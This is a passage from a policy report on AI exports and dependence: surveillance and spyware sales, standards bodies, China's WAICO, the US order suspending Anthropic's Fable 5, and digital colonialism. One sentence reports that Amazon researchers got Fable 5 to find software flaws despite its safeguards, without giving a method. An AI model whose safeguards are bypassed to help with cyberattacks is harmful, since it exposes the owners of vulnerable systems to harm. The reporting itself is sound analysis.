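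DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) likewise attributes African purchases to price, availability and local security problems, and warns that regulation has not kept up. None of the 11 countries in the African study has adequate laws on surveillance, according to Wakabi. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* lists the missing protections, which include independent oversight and a way for victims to seek redress. Because all 11 countries lack these protections, the study can't show how much they would help. A government that bought cameras to watch its opponents also has little reason to pass such laws.

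Demand seems to best explain when less democratic governments buy surveillance technology, and Chinese finance helps explain how poor ones can afford it. The law matters most after the cameras are running. When Maltese citizens objected to a Huawei safe-city project, its director promised that Huawei would not operate the equipment and that the data would stay in Malta. These promises did not limit what the Maltese police could do with the data.

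### Spyware and internet filters

Surveillance exports also include spyware, which secretly takes over a person's phone and comes mainly from Israel and Europe rather than China. Most spyware is not AI, but its effects on rights are similar to those of AI surveillance. Unlike camera networks, which watch everyone in the street, spyware targets a few chosen people and reveals almost everything about them. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can infect a phone without the owner touching anything, read encrypted messages and switch on the microphone.

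Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot found in 2023 that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. Forty-four of them were autocracies, and 56 had bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. Israel's defence ministry must approve NSO's exports, so the Israeli state shares responsibility for them more directly than Beijing does for a sale Huawei arranges by itself. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against serious crime and terrorism, but researchers have found its Pegasus spyware on the phones of journalists and activists in many countries.

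European companies have a similar record. Documents leaked in 2015 showed that the Italian company Hacking Team had sold spyware to Ethiopia and Sudan. Intellexa, a group with companies in Greece and Ireland, sold the spyware Predator, which was used against a Greek journalist and, unsuccessfully, against an opposition leader. The United States put NSO on its trade blacklist in 2021 and Intellexa in 2023. The blacklisting made it harder for them to buy American technology but did not stop them from selling to other governments.

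In December 2021, Reuters reported that someone had used Pegasus to hack the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters related to the country. Avoiding Chinese technology would therefore not necessarily have protected a Ugandan dissident from surveillance.

Internet filtering often combines products from several countries. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* describes a large leak in September 2025 that revealed exports of Chinese censorship systems to customers including Pakistan. Amnesty International found that Pakistan's national filter first used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and that Geedge Networks of China later replaced it with a system that ran partly on American and French equipment. Pakistan also used a German company's product to intercept communications. The Chinese company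 took over after the Canadian one left, which fits the demand explanation.

### American technology in China's own policing

American companies have also sold surveillance technology to authoritarian governments, and their most important customer was China. The Associated Press (2025) investigated these sales using tens of thousands of leaked emails and documents, thousands of government purchase records and more than 100 interviews. It found that American companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over the previous 25 years, selling billions of dollars' worth of technology to the police, other government bodies and surveillance companies.

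According to classified Chinese plans that a whistleblower took out of the country, IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, to design the main policing system of the Golden Shield. The Chinese government used the Golden Shield to censor the internet and pursue the Falun Gong religious movement and others. American companies also introduced predictive policing, which combines records such as calls, payments and journeys to pick out people who might commit a crime or join a protest. In Xinjiang, officials used such systems to score Uyghurs by risk and decide whom to watch or detain.

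IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate knew what their customers wanted and used Communist Party phrases such as "stability maintenance" in their marketing. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance company promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition". IBM and the other companies that replied to the Associated Press said they had complied with all American laws and export controls. Four lawyers thought some of the sales might have violated the spirit of those laws, if not the letter.

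This evidence is stronger than most evidence on Chinese exports to Africa because it includes internal documents from both sellers and buyers. It can't show that China would have failed to build the system without American help. China had the money and engineers to develop much of it eventually, so American sales probably gave it better tools sooner, which still harmed people detained in those years.

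The sales slowed sharply from 2019, after the abuses in Xinjiang led to public anger and sanctions, but they did not stop. *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, by the American security company Recorded Future, finds that Chinese police bodies still regularly acquire American products. Nvidia and Intel chips remain important to their systems, though Nvidia told the Associated Press that it doesn't work with the police in China.

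American companies also sold police systems elsewhere. The Intercept reported in 2019 that IBM had supplied surveillance technology to a police command centre in Davao, in the Philippines, where human rights groups had linked officials to death squads. IBM said it had stopped supplying the centre in 2012.

Chinese companies have since built on the American technology, replaced some of it and sold their own systems to countries such as Iran and Russia, so some of China's exports derive from American ones. The US government restricted the trade only after Chinese companies had learned to make much of the equipment themselves, which was too late to keep that equipment from police forces in other countries.

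## Whose rules and technical standards spread with AI?

AI exports can spread technical standards and governance rules. A technical standard specifies how to build products so that they work together, for example by setting the format in which street cameras send images of faces to a police database. A governance rule determines how people may use those products, for example by requiring police to get a judge's permission before searching that database. A country can accept one without the other. Germany, for example, could buy cameras that follow a Chinese-written standard and still forbid its police to scan crowds.

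Rules and technical standards overlap when a standard describes how a technology is used. If a standard for camera systems lists "finding suspects in a crowd" as a purpose, officials may take this for normal practice, even though the standard doesn't authorise it.

### From proposal to standard

Three organisations matter most for AI standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are independent bodies that run a joint committee on AI.

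| Step | ITU | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Governments, plus companies that pay a fee | One national standards body per country |
| Starting work | A study group agrees to take up a member's proposal | Two thirds of voting members agree, and four or five countries promise experts |
| Drafting | An editor, often from the proposing company, works with other members | Experts from the national bodies write several drafts |
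| Approval | Four weeks for comments, then approval if nobody raises a substantive point | Two thirds of active members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |

If members dispute an ITU text, it goes back to a meeting, where two governments are normally needed to block it. Texts that affect policy or regulation go through a slower procedure, in which the ITU consults every government and a single objection at the final meeting is enough to stop the text. A company that wants a quick result therefore has a reason to present its proposal as purely technical.

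Nationality doesn't neatly determine who has influence in international standards bodies. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has an American secretariat, but it held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei.

### How a standard can favour a supplier

ITU, ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but they can help the company that wrote them. If a standard requires a patented method, competitors may have to pay for a licence. The three bodies ask patent holders to license such methods for free or on reasonable terms, so the fees are usually modest. If a Chinese company charged $10 per camera, for example, the fee on the 12,000-camera system that the Philippines agreed to buy for about $400 million would be $120,000, or 0.03 percent of the price.

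Procurement rules can turn an international standard into an advantage for one company. World Trade Organization agreements encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, and a ministry with few engineers may copy one into its call for bids. The company whose product the standard was based on can comply immediately, while a competitor might need a year to redesign its own.

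Whether a standard reduces or increases lock-in depends on what it covers. A common video format lets a city replace Huawei's cameras without replacing its database. A standard that describes one company's whole system may make it harder for the city to switch suppliers.

Many influential standards never go through a committee. DeepSeek's paid service accepts requests in the format that OpenAI designed, so a developer can switch between the two companies' services with a few changes to the code. The American company's format thus made it easier for customers to leave for a Chinese competitor. Nvidia's CUDA software has the opposite effect because it ties its users to Nvidia's chips.

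### Face recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for face recognition and other surveillance. Besides file formats, the drafts covered uses such as police checks on people in public places and recording when employees arrived at work.

The face recognition texts were still drafts when the Financial Times described them, but the ITU had already adopted some related standards. One from 2015 sets out requirements for video surveillance systems that analyse what they film. Another, which ZTE worked on and the ITU approved in June 2019, covers street lights that can also carry cameras. Outsiders have had trouble following the face recognition drafts since, because the ITU generally shows working documents only to members.

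The main objections came from human rights groups. Lawyers said the drafts strayed from technical specifications into policy. Article 19, a free speech organisation, said almost no experts on human rights or data protection attended the meetings. Many Western companies prefer to write standards in industry bodies, and African governments with little money for standards work have tended to go along with Chinese proposals. The US government later joined the criticism with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for face recognition and surveillance.

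Little evidence suggests that the ITU's standards changed what governments bought. Chinese policing platforms had already spread widely by 2019, when the ITU's face recognition standards were still drafts. Loans, prices and local demand explain those sales better. Nobody seems to have compared purchases before and after a standard took effect, or counted how many calls for bids cite one. The claim that Chinese companies use the ITU to win surveillance contracts is therefore plausible but unproven.

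Buyers can check how well face recognition systems work using accuracy tests run by NIST, the US standards agency. The Chinese company Yitu came near the top of these tests in the late 2010s and advertised its results, so the tests may have helped to sell Chinese surveillance technology.

### China's diplomatic programme

China has also sought a larger role in writing AI governance rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In its capacity-building plan that September, China promised ten training programmes by the end of 2025. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes Indonesians and Laotians studying industrial automation in Suzhou, China, "along with the Chinese perspective on AI". The United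 States similarly sponsors a course in Burkina Faso that teaches digital skills based on American technology.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in July 2025, calls for shared infrastructure, cross-border open-source communities and more work on standards at the ITU, ISO and IEC. China wrote the plan alone, and it is not binding.

In September 2026, President Xi proposed a BRICS open-source community that would cover language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge. Such a community could spread standards without a vote, because engineers who build on Alibaba's Qwen models also adopt the company's file formats and tools. But it is still a proposal, and companies such as Alibaba may not contribute their best models.

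### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most ambitious part of the programme is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced WAICO's creation the day after the signing, but the treaty needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Unless a third country has ratified the treaty, WAICO doesn't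 yet legally exist.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists 37 members of WAICO. They include Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, Senegal, Malaysia, Iran and Serbia. The United States, Japan, India and all EU countries are not members. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that share.

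According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the treaty limits WAICO to civilian AI. It allows WAICO to match suppliers with buyers, organise training, encourage open-source work, and "align and coordinate" its members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A council of all the members makes decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. If all 38 countries ratify, 26 will make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. If only three ratify, two votes could carry one.

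Magliveras thinks that WAICO could issue binding rules, but Chinese officials describe a milder role. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) reports that WAICO will be a platform for exchange that puts no unnecessary constraints on members and leaves them free to work with others. Its priority will be training and access to technology. That is a change of emphasis from 2025, when the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

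China can benefit from WAICO even without binding rules. It is by far the largest AI supplier among the members, so a service that matches suppliers with buyers will probably bring customers to Chinese companies. Companies may also contribute money if the council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's aims, so Huawei could help fund an organisation that coordinates the standards for Huawei's products.

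### The American position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against.

Part of this distrust is reasonable. In a body where every state has one vote, governments that censor their own citizens could help write rules on what a model may say. American officials also fear that slow international negotiations would delay useful technology. But a government can't amend draft rules if it doesn't take part in the negotiations. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, share the administration's concern about China and argue that the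 United States should take part for that reason.

The United States prefers to spread its standards through products and agreements with partners it chooses. A ministry that installs a full-stack export package gets American data tools and security measures that no committee has voted on. In October 2025 the United States signed technology agreements with Japan and South Korea that include cooperation on AI policy and standards. Its chip agreement with Qatar sets rules on who may use the chips and lets American officials check compliance. Such rules are easier to enforce than anything in WAICO's treaty, because a country that breaks them could lose its supply. They also give other countries less say, since the United States negotiates with one government at a time and controls the technology that government wants.

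### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French initiative. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Some leading American companies therefore made undemanding promises that their own government did not.

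### A voice for the excluded or protection for the state?

Supporters see China's programme as a response to the real exclusion of many countries from AI governance. Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO answered the call of the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and seven belonged to all of them. No African country helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the EU ratified in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

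WAICO's treaty partly supports this reading. Any state can apply to join, poorer members can pay less, and Magliveras describes no Chinese veto. Members can also sign other agreements, as Georgia has done with the European convention. But membership is worth little to a country without experts to take part. A country that can't afford to send engineers to the ITU will have the same problem at WAICO in Shanghai, unless WAICO's training covers how to write and challenge standards as well as how to use Chinese products.

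Critics think the programme protects governments from criticism and helps Chinese companies. Wong and Fedasiuk point out that a safety test from a Chinese government think tank includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. They expect the spread of Chinese rules to lower barriers for Chinese developers and raise costs for American ones.

The treaty's wording partly supports the first charge. None of the purposes and functions that Magliveras lists mentions human rights. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China and Russia, has also called for coordinating AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Sovereignty protects Russian censors as well as a Brazilian court's right to regulate AI. The European convention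 requires its parties to protect human rights and provide remedies, but lets them exempt national security work, which covers some of the most intrusive surveillance.

The charge that China is exporting its own rules is harder to support. If every government may choose its own rules, it may also reject China's, and some WAICO members have followed other models. Kazakhstan, whose president praised China's leadership in founding WAICO, passed an AI law in November 2025 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does. Vietnam did the same a month later. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law has more in common with China's, but it long predates WAICO, and Vietnam's one-party state had its own reasons to control the internet.

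WAICO has done little so far that could support either reading, because it was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves concede that Chinese diplomacy on AI may have been more performance than substance. WAICO's first projects should be more revealing than its treaty. It will be especially useful to see whether WAICO tells a Kenyan ministry that asks for a language model about Gemma and Sunflower as well as Qwen.

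## How much choice do recipient countries have?

Recipient countries can choose among many models but few suppliers of chips. A ministry in Ghana can download a Chinese, American or French model in an afternoon, but almost any large data centre it builds will need American-designed processors. Most governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers, but they also want useful AI soon and at a low price, which usually means buying from those suppliers.

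### What governments and developers ask for

In its 2024 Continental AI Strategy, the African Union calls for African skills, data and computing power, along with help from foreign partners. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a $60 billion AI fund, most of which they would have to raise from others. Brazil set aside about $4 billion over four years in its 2024 plan, partly for a supercomputer and models trained on Brazilian Portuguese. Southeast Asian governments have been more concerned with keeping investors, and the AI guide their regional association, ASEAN, published in 2024 is voluntary.

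None of these plans commits a region to Chinese or American suppliers. Plans are only moderate evidence of what governments want, because a government can easily write that its country should own its technology. Purchases are better evidence, and Kenya and Malaysia have both dealt with Chinese and American suppliers.

Developers have more immediate concerns. Munga says African developers look for affordability, access and agency, where agency means being able to adapt a model and keep using it on their own terms. The teams behind Sunflower and SEA-LION had that freedom, and both used it to build on Chinese and American models.

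### Whom the public trusts

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Sixty percent distrusted China, 48 percent distrusted the United States and 34 percent distrusted the EU.

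Opinion in Africa and Indonesia was much friendlier to both powers. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria and Kenya trusted the United States, as did at least half in South Africa and Indonesia. In all four countries, more people trusted China than distrusted it. Many people in these countries therefore trust both, which complicates any effort by Washington or Beijing to make them choose one.

Latin Americans were less trusting of the EU. No more than a third of adults in each of Mexico, Argentina and Brazil trusted it on AI. Trust also varied with people's attitudes to AI itself. Among Brazilians who were mainly excited about AI, 58 percent trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30 percent of those who were mainly concerned. In Mexico, the equivalent figures for trust in China were 56 percent and 32 percent.

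The survey covered only three countries in sub-Saharan Africa, three in Latin America and one in Southeast Asia. Its questions were also about trust in regulation, and a Kenyan who trusts the EU to write AI rules may still prefer ChatGPT.

In 2026, the consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI capability. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought China was ahead of the United States, but that China was not the most trusted. The strongest public models are still American, so China's reputation for AI capability is stronger than its products justify.

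### What stops working, and how soon

A supplier's power over a customer depends on what happens after the supplier leaves. The table assumes that the customer has made no preparations.

| What the supplier withdraws | What stops | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Expansion and repairs, while installed chips keep working | Expansion at once, existing services over several years |
| Cloud services | Every application on the service, and access to the data stored there | Within minutes or hours |
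| A closed model | Every feature that calls the model | Within minutes or hours |
| Updates to an open-weight model | Nothing, but the model becomes outdated and its developer no longer fixes its faults | Over months or years |

A country that could no longer replace its data centre chips would fall behind without suddenly losing service, because chips wear out slowly. If 5 percent of a data centre's working chips failed each year, 77 percent would still work after five years, though they would be very outdated by then. Nvidia says that its processors contain no mechanism for switching them off remotely.

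A downloaded model is the safest layer because its developer loses control of the weights after publishing them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But users can still lose access to the machines that run it. A hospital that runs Qwen on an American cloud could lose service as fast as one that uses Claude, though it would recover sooner if it had kept a copy of the model and could find other chips.

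*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that free Chinese models create dependence in a different way, by drawing customers towards the technology that Chinese companies sell alongside them. Developers who run the same models on American chips and clouds avoid this dependence, but Chinese companies may eventually stop releasing free models. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that the Chinese government has done much to support open-weight models and may not continue to do so.

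### The order to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic released two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

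Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model.

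The order's legal basis was uncertain. Tech Policy Press points out that the weights of a hosted model stay in the United States and only access to its abilities crosses the border. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members doubted whether existing law covered it. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its dispute did not settle the question. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue, saying that its business was seriously harmed when its Canadian teams lost access.

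The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor.

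The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter, and access returned the next day. Foreign users had been without both models for nearly three weeks. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. That was true, but they had only had it for three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Few organisations can have rebuilt an essential service around Fable 5 in that time. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total losses abroad.

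Nationality mattered more when access returned. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. A British bank that relied on Mythos to find flaws in its systems would therefore have had to wait longer than an American competitor.

The order damaged confidence more than it disrupted services. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reports alarm in India as well as Europe. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that executives feared the order would undercut the full-stack export programme, which depends on convincing foreign governments that American AI is reliable.

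The next cut-off might be just as hard to predict. In June the administration also set up a framework under which it examines advanced models before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A health ministry can plan more easily around a strict published rule than around an unpublished one.

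### The prosecutor's email

An older American case involved office software. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. But heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* also quotes a Microsoft spokesperson on "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both statements can be true if the court kept its service and only Khan lost his account. It is still unclear who disconnected Khan's account. Microsoft and the court have declined to explain, and the court may have done it to protect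 everyone else's access.

*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news site Justice Info, explains why a company might do more than the law requires. An American who provides services to a person under sanctions risks up to 20 years in prison, and terms such as "material support" are vague. By December 2025 the sanctions covered eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors and had slowed its work but not stopped it. The court backed up its evidence in case Microsoft withdrew, and in October it confirmed plans to replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state company. It still used Microsoft's technology to manage evidence, which shows that switching can be slow even for an organisation with a strong reason to hurry.

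The French AI and Digital Council's note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists two more cases. One is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC who can no longer use American digital services because of the sanctions. The other is Adobe's 2019 suspension of its software in Venezuela, a weaker example than the council suggests. Adobe announced that it would close Venezuelan accounts, but it obtained an American licence around the deadline and continued to serve the country.

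Companies can also cut off customers without an order. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It acted after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for the mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people who condemned the treatment of Khan welcomed this decision. A supplier's power to stop a service can protect rights as well as threaten them, and a customer that escapes this power also loses the protection.

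### Has China done the same?

There seems to be no publicly known case of Beijing ordering a Chinese company to cut foreigners off from an AI model or cloud service. This is weak evidence of restraint, because far fewer foreign organisations depend on Chinese cloud services than on American ones, so Beijing has had fewer chances, and a Chinese company would find it harder than Anthropic to publish such an order.

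China has used other technology in this way. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, Beijing blocked chip exports from the company's factory in China. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers abroad had to cut production. Commercial disputes can have similar effects. In November 2024, solar power equipment made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States during a dispute over who had the right to sell it there.

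Beijing is also preparing legal tools to restrict AI exports. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, shortly before President Xi pledged in Shanghai to support open-source models. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models deployed abroad but not access through an API.

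The American order cut off remote access to a hosted model, whereas the Chinese proposal would leave remote access alone and control the transfer of the technology itself, which could include the weights that foreigners download. If China enforced such a rule strictly, the customers who had tried hardest to be independent by downloading models would lose their supply of new ones, though their existing copies would still work. Customers who send their data to China could carry on as before.

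So far Beijing has used its oversight to permit exports. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration in October that lets them release models openly and license them abroad. But Beijing can also refuse to register a company.

### India, the Gulf and France

Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states are giving poorer countries new choices. France's Mistral, the strongest European developer, offers another. All three depend on foreign technology themselves.

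| Supplier | What it offers abroad | Whose chips | Whose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Open-source identity software, payment systems and language tools | Mostly American for AI, ordinary servers for the rest | Its own, some of them built on foreign models |
| G42, UAE | Data centres, cloud services and Arabic models | American, from Nvidia and Cerebras | Its own and its American partners', and at least one built on Qwen |
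| Mistral, France | Open-weight and closed models that customers can host themselves | American, from Nvidia | Its own |

India exports public digital systems more than it exports AI. These systems let people prove who they are and send money by phone, and a government can later build AI services on them. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have all used MOSIP, open-source identity software from an institute in Bangalore. A country that adopts it can hire any engineer to maintain it, so it creates less lock-in than a private company's system. It can still do harm, because police can use a national fingerprint database, and people whose prints the machines can't read may lose benefits. India also uses foreign AI as well as supplying its own. The Indian company Sarvam built one of its 2025 models on a model from the French company Mistral, though it has since trained others from scratch.

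The UAE announced a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, but G42's planned data centre at Olkaria, Kenya, has not yet been built. So far, these pledges show what the UAE intends more than what it can supply. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its systems to satisfy Washington, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Yet K2 Think, a model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A Kenyan ministry that chose G42 to avoid relying on the US or China would get American chips, an American cloud and possibly a Chinese model.

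Of the three, Mistral has the most independent models. Customers can run them on their own premises, and in 2025 the company released one designed for Arabic and several South Asian languages. But its models lag behind the best American ones, according to Nolan, and its data centre near Paris uses Nvidia processors. France is unlikely to lose access to these chips because it is a close American ally. A country that buys from Mistral gains a supplier under European law, which is an improvement for a court or newspaper that fears American sanctions. But the country still depends indirectly on American export policy.

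### Ways to depend less

A second supplier is the cheapest protection against losing an AI service. Suppose a tax authority has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its main AI service for 20 days, and each lost day costs $200,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If keeping a second model ready costs $50,000 a year and would shorten the interruption to one day, it cuts the expected loss by $190,000. An office that would lose only $5,000 a day has an expected loss of $5,000 a year, less than the cost of the second model, so it should probably accept the risk.

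The second supplier should also be subject to a different government. A ministry that uses both Claude and GPT can switch to GPT if Anthropic raises its prices, but the US government could cut off both with one order. Adding an open-weight model from any country would give the ministry a backup in that case. The ministry would need to test it regularly, since a backup that nobody has tried in the local language may fail when it is needed.

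Local hosting helps less than many governments assume. The French council warns that keeping data and computing power in France would not stop a supplier from shutting down an American service there, although it might help French officials in negotiations. The supplier could cancel the software licence or refuse to let users log in. Local machines give real protection when the country also holds the weights, the data and the encryption keys and employs people who can run the system. Even then, expansion depends on chips, and the American licence rule of November 2026 showed that Malaysia and Brazil do not control how many they get.

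Countries could also buy together and share the kind of guarantee that stalled the Olkaria project. If five governments jointly guaranteed $100 million a year and used only $80 million, each would pay $4 million for idle machines, which is easier to afford than one government paying $20 million. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Choosing where to put the machines is the difficult part, because every member except the host would still have its data under a foreign government's law. Sharing a model is easier. Institutions from across Latin America, led by a Chilean research centre, built Latam-GPT, though they started from Meta's Llama.

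Full independence is out of reach for almost every country. The EU gets more than 80 percent of its digital technology from outside the bloc. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package that it expects to need €422 billion over ten years, but it had not settled who would pay. Brazil's $4 billion is less than 1 percent of that amount. The European package would require only about a tenth of public cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control, which critics call feeble. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* finds that Britain and Europe still rely heavily on American companies despite the rhetoric about independence.

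Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop efficient models that need less electricity and smaller data centres. She questioned whether an expensive race makes sense if it closes a gap of only a few percentage points. Her advice suits poorer countries even better. To answer questions about crop diseases in Wolof, Senegal needs a tested model on machines it controls and a few engineers who stay in the country, not a model that matches Anthropic's. It can rent stronger models for the work that requires them. The argument is weaker for cyber defence, because a defender with a year-old model may face an attacker with a new one.

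### Is this digital colonialism?

Critics of this dependence often call it "digital colonialism". In an influential 2019 version of this criticism, Michael Kwet, a scholar of technology and society, argued that American companies dominate poorer countries by owning the software, hardware and networks those countries rely on. Xi uses similar language and, according to the IAPP, presents China's support for open models as a protection against "new historical injustices".

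The charge of colonialism depends on three premises: that foreign companies take data or labour for much less than they are worth, that decisions and profits stay abroad, and that the recipient country has no realistic way to refuse or leave. All three must hold. For example, a country that can easily leave a bad deal is not a colony, even if it is dissatisfied with the terms.

Good evidence supports the first premise in some cases. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through an American contractor, took home less than $2 an hour. Rest of World later reported that Chinese AI companies were hiring young Kenyans through middlemen to label videos for a few dollars a day. Data are harder to value, because one more person's messages add almost nothing to a model, while a rare collection of recordings in Acholi may add a lot. Some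 African researchers now license such collections so that people in developing countries can use them freely, but ask richer users to give something in return.

The second premise fits nearly every exporter. Profits from Azure go to the United States, interest on the Konza loan goes to China, and G42 would own the Olkaria centre. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since a Ugandan company can build on Qwen or Gemma and keep what it earns. Users still have to pay for computing, as the IAPP points out, but this bears little resemblance to colonial extraction, especially when the money doesn't go to the model's developer.

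How easily a country can switch suppliers depends most on the layer of technology. It can replace a model in weeks or months and a cloud service in a year or two. A 20-year loan binds it for much longer, even if it stops using the equipment. It has few alternatives to American advanced chips until Huawei can export in quantity. Judged by how hard it is to leave, the charge is strongest against American control of chips and against secret Chinese loans that require a Chinese contractor. It is weak against free Chinese or American models and against India's open-source software. Despite France's history in Africa, the charge doesn't fit the French company Mistral, because its presence there is too small.

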